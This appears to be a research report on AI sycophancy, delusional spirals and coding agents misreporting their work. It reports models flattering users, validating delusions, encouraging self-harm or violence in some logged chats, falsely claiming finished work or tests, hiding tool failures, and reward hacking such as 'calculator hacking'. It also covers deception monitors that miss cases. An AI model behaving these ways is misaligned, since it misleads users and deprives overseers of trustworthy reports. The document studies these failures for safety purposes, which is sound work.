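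The studies also had different results for emotional appeals. In SPINE, the assistant's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional messages, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. Yang and colleagues found that emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition. Their design is better for isolating the effect of emotion, because they applied every kind of pressure to every question. SPINE's simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the assistant was already weakening. But it also wrote its appeals to fit the conversation, which may make them more persuasive than prepared ones.

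### The UNESCO climate study

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a large test of models' knowledge of climate change. Models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that every model gave way on some answers, and that some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

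The most widely repeated figure, eight in ten, is the share of changed answers that changed at the first objection, not of all answers. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. If about a third of the answers changed, the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of all answers.

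Global Issues doesn't name the 15 models, so readers can't tell from its account whether the newest ones did better. Still, the results agree with those of Yang and colleagues on when models give way. In their study, 84% of the wrong answers and positions that models ended with first appeared after the first push. SPINE also found many later failures, probably because its simulated user kept raising new arguments.

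Scepticism alone may not have the same effect as a direct objection. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with users who expressed doubt about established science. The models didn't shift towards treating both sides as equally credible, and some asserted the scientific consensus more strongly. A model has no earlier answer to abandon when a sceptical user asks their first question, which may explain part of the difference.

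### When an objection should change an answer

A user's objection is evidence that an answer is wrong, since people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a fact, and a user whose past objections were right 60% of the time disagrees. To calculate with Bayes' rule how much the objection should lower the model's confidence, we also need to know how often the user objects to right answers and how often to wrong ones.

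Assume that the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. If half the answers this user saw in the past were wrong, 60% of the objections were correct, as required. The model's confidence should then become

0.95 × 0.40 / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 92.7%

The model should keep its answer. But the same 60% record can come from a much more selective user, as the next two rows show.

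| Past answers that were wrong | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Model's confidence after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 92.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 76.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.1% | 40.0% |

In the last row, the user almost never objects to a right answer, so an objection is strong evidence that the answer is wrong, and the model should doubt it. An assistant usually doesn't have these rates, but it can ask why the user disagrees or check a source, and either would be more informative than the objection alone.

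Repeating an objection adds little evidence, because a user who was mistaken the first time will probably make the same mistake again. Even a model that wrongly treated each repetition as independent evidence would keep its answer until the eighth objection from the first user in the table, when its confidence would fall below 50%.

### Are models updating or trying to please?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give way mainly because they use information in the conversation and give too much weight to what the user says. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on difficult multiple-choice questions. The models followed false claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than the same claims from users. They also followed a source more often when the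 prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

The team then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as before. If the models agreed only when it could win this user's approval, hiding the answer from the user should have reduced the effect. But this doesn't rule out preference training as the original cause, because a habit learned from people's approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

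Shapira and colleagues also found that making models less sycophantic can make them less likely to accept good suggestions. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%, averaged over questions where the user was right and questions where the user was wrong. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore resisted bad suggestions partly by resisting good ones. Instructions to be less sycophantic also made the models less likely to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models worse at changing their answers when they should.

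The strongest evidence against reasonable updating is that some models give way regardless of how confident they were in their original answer. A Bayesian model would give up low-confidence answers much more readily than high-confidence ones. But Yao and colleagues found that when a user proposed a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 abandoned all of its highest-confidence correct answers at every training stage after the base model. They call this compliance. Qwen 2.5 updated more reasonably, giving up nearly all of its lowest-confidence answers but only about a quarter of its highest-confidence ones, so a model can learn to update without always giving in.

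A model that changes its answer only because it treats the user's claim as evidence should change back when the user withdraws the claim. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this on seven older open models, each with two sets of questions. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then took it back. In at least 11 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, the retraction did not restore the model's original behaviour. Deleting the earlier argument from the conversation restored it in all 14, so a user who realises they have misled an assistant may do better to start a new chat than to correct the old one.

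## What do long or personal conversations do to users' beliefs?

In some long conversations, neither the user nor the assistant corrects a mistake, and each message makes it look better supported.

A hypothetical user thinks he has found a pattern in the digits of pi and asks whether it could mean anything. The assistant calls the pattern remarkable and suggests that it might affect encryption. The user hadn't thought of encryption, so he asks how serious the threat is. Both are now treating the pattern as real and important, and the assistant writes its next reply to fit. The assistant introduced the idea about encryption, but the user can easily take it as independent confirmation of his discovery.

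*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how such delusions might arise, notes that people use "sycophancy" to mean both validating a belief and elaborating on it. Validation can make the user surer of what he already thinks, while elaboration gives him something new to believe.

### How a spiral can mislead a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this process with a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

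1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
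4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each message multiplies the odds of one view or the other by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so the user becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once the messages pointing to danger outnumber the rest by 12 (1.5¹² is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)¹², or less than 1%. When every reply was sycophantic, the user became that sure within 100 rounds in about half of the simulated conversations, because the first opinion the user happened to state tended to decide the outcome. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

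Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her claim 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports her claim, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but didn't fully protect her.

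The simulation shows that users can spiral without being foolish or irrational. It doesn't measure how often real users spiral, because the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult. Most real people also start with strong reasons to doubt an outlandish idea, and Chandra and colleagues found fewer spirals when the simulated user began closer to the truth.

### What memory and personal details add

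The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. A real assistant also has the earlier conversation and often a stored profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested the effect of this extra context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, about things like coursework, writing and travel.

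The team then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

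| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A short profile had a much larger effect than the full history in three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the personal details. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since filling the context with unrelated conversations raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini. GPT 5.1's results show that a model can use personal context without becoming more agreeable, at least on these questions.

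The students rated how closely political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views. Chat history alone made no significant difference, but when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale.

The team built its own memory profiles because companies don't expose their products' memory features for this kind of testing, so the effect in ChatGPT or Gemini may be larger or smaller. The study also measured only what the models wrote, not whether the students' beliefs changed.

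### How often Claude conversations could distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude conversations held on Anthropic's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their results give an idea of how common the problem is in ordinary use. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool that gave them ratings and summaries instead of the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for *reality distortion potential*, the potential to leave the user with distorted beliefs about the world.

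| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a minor error uncorrected |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information |

Opus rated roughly 1,100 conversations in the sample as severe (0.076%, or about one in 1,300). Some of these may not involve delusions, since fabricated information also counts as severe.

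More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" counts as agreement even if the person chose "moderate". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have received a full rating. One in 1,300 is therefore a rough estimate of how common the problem is.

Most importantly, the figure measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because many users never return to describe what they did. But it's impossible to tell from the transcripts what those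 users would have believed without Claude, and the classifier may have misread some of the conversations.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, Claude most often validated what the user already believed. The next most common fault was false precision about something no one could know. Outright fabrication was rare, so a fact-checker looking for invented claims would miss much of the distortion. The beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In most cases the distortion grew during the conversation, as the user asked for validation and built on each reply.

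Rates varied widely by topic, though Sharma and colleagues report this breakdown only for a broader measure, which also includes handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall average low.

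The team also rated four *amplifying factors*: how vulnerable the user was, how emotionally attached they were to Claude, how much they depended on it and how far they treated it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The more severe each factor was, the more often conversations had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

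### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise, but it took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Fewer people may also have sent feedback about simple failures as the models improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the remaining feedback.

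Conversations with moderate or severe potential for the problems that worried the researchers received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also higher when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because someone who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to mark the conversation down. It was lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret.

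A developer that trained directly on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts, using it to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The model did not strongly favour or discourage the risky replies. This result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it means that this kind of training can't be relied on to remove risky replies.

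### Chat logs from 19 users who reported harm

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the long chat histories of 19 people, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The people or their families reported psychological harm, and one user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

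The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. For example, one code marks messages in which the chatbot attributes grand significance to the user's ideas, and another marks messages in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message, using the three previous messages as context.

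Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the remaining conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have become romantic.

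The most widely applicable finding, the share of chatbot messages with some mark of sycophancy, is also the least certain. The paper gives this share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include messages that only summarise what the user said, which assistants also do in healthy conversations. When people checked 560 of Gemini's labels, they agreed with 77.9% of them, and agreement was far lower for some codes.

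Two of the researchers checked every message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these, but encouraged or enabled it after 9.9%. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. According to the paper's chart, chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of these cases and discouraged them in 16.7%. One passage gives 17% as the figure for encouragement, probably a mix-up of the two figures.

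These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 users had such signs. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell which chatbot behaviors set these cases apart.

### Experiments with advice about conflicts

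The best evidence that agreeable replies change people's minds comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science*. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often.

The headline figure appears to be the average of three results, 48, 51 and 47, which makes it a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, or more than double. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions.

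The rates count only replies that clearly endorsed the user's action or clearly didn't. For general advice, the typical model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so its rate leaves out most of its replies.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, randomly assigning each person to receive either affirmation or criticism of what they had done in a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in the conflict and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to affirm or criticise their actions. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how far the affirmed group's ratings differed from the criticised group's.

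| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

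People nonetheless preferred the affirming replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were more willing to return to it. Some called the affirming models "objective" or "honest". Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced both groups equally. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

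The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from affirmation making one surer of itself and how much from criticism making the other less sure. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. In the live chats, no one established who had been at fault, so a participant who felt more in the right wasn't necessarily more mistaken. The experiments also measured judgements and intentions soon after a single exchange about a fairly minor conflict, so the results may not apply to months of conversation about a secret mission.

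### Do assistants create false beliefs, or do troubled users seek agreement?

These findings do not prove that chatbots cause delusions. People who are losing touch with reality may look for agreement wherever they can find it. In the Claude study, users in distorting conversations usually asked for validation, and vulnerable users had more of these conversations. People also had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, and those technologies did not necessarily cause them.

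Random assignment rules out this objection for the advice experiments, because people who crave agreement were equally likely to end up in either group. The difference between the two groups' judgements must therefore have come from the replies. The objection still applies to delusions, because no one can ethically try to induce them in an experiment.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 users to test whether chatbots merely echo their users' delusions. The chatbot's messages helped to predict when the user would next write something delusional, even after taking the user's own earlier messages into account. They shouldn't have helped if the chatbot was merely echoing the user. A model with influence in both directions also fitted the logs far better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

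A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest accumulated effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would send another. This fits the account in which a chatbot's elaborations become context for its later replies. It also suggests that reducing flattery wouldn't be enough, because an assistant would also have to recover from false claims it had already made.

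Prediction doesn't prove causation, however. A sleepless week could make a user both write more delusional messages and ask for more extreme replies. The chatbot could also seem to be influencing itself simply because the conversation stays on one delusional subject. The labels are uncertain too, since human raters agreed with the grader on only about two-thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional.

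The experiments show that affirming replies, compared with critical ones, can shift ordinary people's judgement. The Claude study shows that assistants sometimes validate false beliefs in everyday use, and the chat logs show the same behaviour throughout some very harmful cases. No one has shown that people become more deluded over months with an agreeable assistant than similar people do with one that corrects them.

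The sceptic's explanation doesn't rule out harm from the assistants either, since a person may seek agreement because he is unwell, and getting it may then make him worse. A company could test this without trying to induce delusions in anyone, by randomly giving some users a less agreeable version of its assistant and comparing how their beliefs and other users' beliefs develop.

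## When do assistants misreport what they have done?

An assistant that finishes a task usually writes a short account of what it did. Users have more trouble checking this account than other factual claims. They can look up a date, but to check that the assistant ran 14 software tests, they need a log of the commands it ran, and many users never see one.

Misreporting matters most with *coding agents*, which edit files and run commands on their own, sometimes for hours. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

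### Four kinds of false report

An assistant can report an action it didn't take. One agent in that study said it had added an explanatory tooltip in seven places, including a button on a chart. It had loaded the tooltip's code there but never added the tooltip to the button.

An assistant can also report a check it never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program had produced the required output in two trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

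An assistant can conceal a tool failure, for example by answering from memory when its search tool returns an error and not mentioning the error. It can also falsely claim to be working in the background, for example by telling a user that it is still compiling a spreadsheet when nothing is running.

Most false reports exaggerate what the work achieved rather than invent actions. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its results, sometimes after making real edits and passing tests. Only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. Invented actions may be more common than that, since the sample contains only claims that users challenged.

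Whether a false report counts as deception depends on what evidence the agent had. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in agents, counts a report as deceptive only if the agent's records show signs that it was aware of a failure or a skipped check and then reported the opposite. Code that fails a hidden test isn't enough, because the agent may have had no sign of the fault. Yang's team counts a claim as unfaithful whether or not the agent had such a sign, so the team's 37% figure includes honest mistakes.

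### How often it happens

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI published deception rates for conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. A monitoring model read each reply's chain of thought and flagged about 4.8% of replies from the older o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. In December, OpenAI put the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6%. Besides false reports of actions, these rates include fabricated citations and answers that were more confident than the reasoning behind them.

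OpenAI tested the GPT-5 monitor on a separate set of conversations, where it caught an estimated 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% depends on how common deception was in the set. If one conversation in ten was deceptive, then out of 1,000 conversations the monitor would flag 84 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 20 of the 900 honest ones. At that false-alarm rate, about 2.2%, every flag on gpt-5-thinking could be a false alarm. As with other graders, the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either model's rate alone.

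Williams and colleagues later published separate rates for several kinds of false report in ChatGPT's reasoning models.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question, but hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

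False claims about tools tripled between the two models, to about one reply in 480. Promises of background work halved, to one in 12,000.

These rates are far below the 37% for coding agents, partly because the units differ. The 37% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim, and each report had nearly six checkable claims on average. The published results imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims were spread randomly, about 73% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share was about half that, so unfaithful claims cluster in some reports, as factual errors do. The ChatGPT figures also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

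It is hard to tell whether coding agents are misreporting their work less often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that problems overall became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. But false reports made up a growing share of those problems, so false reports could have become either more or less frequent per message.

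### Two reports that users acted on

In one session described by Yang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to fix a server that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and assured the user that they would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user objected, and found that the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

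In another session, an agent had to update a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that other programmers review before accepting. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user then found that the pull request still showed conflicts, because the agent had uploaded the work to the project's main repository while the pull request was tracking the contributor's own copy. The tests really had passed, but they didn't check whether the work had reached the right place.

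Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and under six minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing between messages. They also cover only false reports that someone caught, and a user who accepts one may lose much more time later.

The agent's records often contain the evidence to catch a false report. When the team gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. A detector built on the same model and given guidance based on the errors the team had catalogued caught 87%, and about 9% of the claims it flagged were false alarms.

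### Why training may reward a false report

The leading explanation resembles the one for guessing. Suppose that during training a model can't finish a programming task, and the grader sees only its final message. An honest admission scores 0.2 points, while a false claim of success scores 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. If the grader catches half of the false claims, they score 0.5 points on average, so training makes them more common. Admissions would score higher on average only if the grader caught more than 80% of false claims. Raising the score for an admission to 0.6 would also give honesty the higher average, even if the grader still caught only half.

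OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-5-thinking, giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some tasks had broken tools, some lacked a file or image the model needed, and some were too large to finish. The table shows how often each model's replies were deceptive in tests of similar situations.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
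|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need a browsing tool, with the tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

The results fit the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on the kinds of situation it had trained the model to handle. The results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to admit these failures than of why o3 concealed them.

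Two other findings support the explanation. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that predicts what software tools will return. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. In *AgentSWE*, nine final reports contradicted the agents' records, and in all nine the agents claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the records. If the errors were random, some agents should have reported failures that hadn't happened.

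However, confident wording doesn't fool every grader. Yang's team also cites an experiment in which fixed, persuasive replies that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards that companies use, so they can still only guess how much of the misreporting in today's commercial assistants comes from graders. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a grader that reads only the final message and the other with a grader that also reads the log. OpenAI accepts that models may also learn some deception from deceptive text in pretraining.

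Some false reports have simpler causes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking answered questions about missing images more readily than earlier models, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, which left no room to say that the image was missing. Many of the coding cases also look like poor judgement rather than bluffing. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user it should start normally, but it hung on the user's first try.

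### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. For example, a user might ask how much rents in Leeds have risen since 2020. The model could use the browser tool to calculate a percentage from figures recalled from training, then present the answer as something it looked up. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user would wrongly believe that a current source supports the answer.

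OpenAI named the behaviour *calculator hacking* and classes it as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. One guess is that training rewarded the model for using the browser without checking whether it had looked anything up. OpenAI later also called the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a second guess, that a calculation leaves the model with no web page to cite.

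According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 models studied. Its rate must therefore have exceeded 322 per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 fabricated facts.

OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. It later had GPT-5.1 write new replies to real past conversations, and an automated audit of those replies identified calculator hacking as a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that the same audit would have caught it before release.

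According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI then added calculator hacking to the deception checks it ran before releasing its next general reasoning model. By then the behaviour was much rarer, at 11.0 replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.2. Even with the added check, it rose again to 35.2 in GPT-5.4, far above OpenAI's forecast.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra misreports its actions. The first gives a model coding tasks and measures how often its final reply misleads the user about its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, misled users four times as often as Astra. The second gives a model a task that would normally require a search, but makes the search tool unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to admit that it couldn't search.

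OpenAI ran both models at maximum reasoning effort. It also left out the standard developer prompt, which is meant to prevent this kind of deception in its products. It chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonest replies, and in the search test it deliberately broke the tool. The ratios therefore compare the models under conditions that encourage false reports, and a user can't infer from them how often either model will make one. For example, a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 4% against 1%.

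The gap was smaller when OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with each model. A monitor raised lower-severity flags on 19.5% of Sol's tasks and 13.6% of Astra's, a reduction of about 30%. OpenAI usually rates overclaiming success as low in severity, but the flags cover many other behaviours, so false reports alone could have fallen by more or less than that. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. Part of the reduction may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

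## Why do tests before release miss these failures?

The best-documented failure that got past a developer's tests is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had a warning before release but went ahead anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

At that time OpenAI checked each ChatGPT update in several ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. It ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking with the model, which was informally called a "vibe check". Finally, in an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result didn't directly block a release.

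The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model's results on fixed tests looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on users. Users preferred the replies from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

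Some of the staff who had talked with the model said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the model. Its release process had no sycophancy test that could have measured what made the testers uneasy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem and lacked only a measurement of it.

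OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but not all of it, because the restored version, from late March, had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. In March, he and other company leaders also received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

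The A/B test probably missed the problem because it counted the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its replies are sounder. Artificial prompts can't explain the miss, since the test involved real people with real questions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, adds that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may enjoy a flattering reply at first but stop trusting the assistant after many of them.

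OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### When a test set has a different mix from real use

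A missing test is easy to add once someone knows about the failure. But even a test that targets the failure can give misleading results if its prompts differ from what users ask.

A model's failure rate in use is the sum, over all the situations it meets, of each situation's share of traffic multiplied by the failure rate in that situation:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here w is a situation's share of traffic and f is the model's failure rate there. A test score is the same kind of sum, but the shares depend on which prompts the developer chose. In this invented example, half of the test questions are hard, compared with only 5% of real questions.

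| Failure rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 2% | 4% |
| Hard questions | 30% | 20% |
| Test set (50% hard) | 16% | 12% |
| Real use (5% hard) | 3.4% | 4.8% |

Model B scores better on the test, but releasing it would give users about 40% more failures than releasing Model A. Model A is the better choice whenever fewer than one question in six is hard. Both test scores are accurate, and more testing with the same mix of questions would not reveal the mistake.

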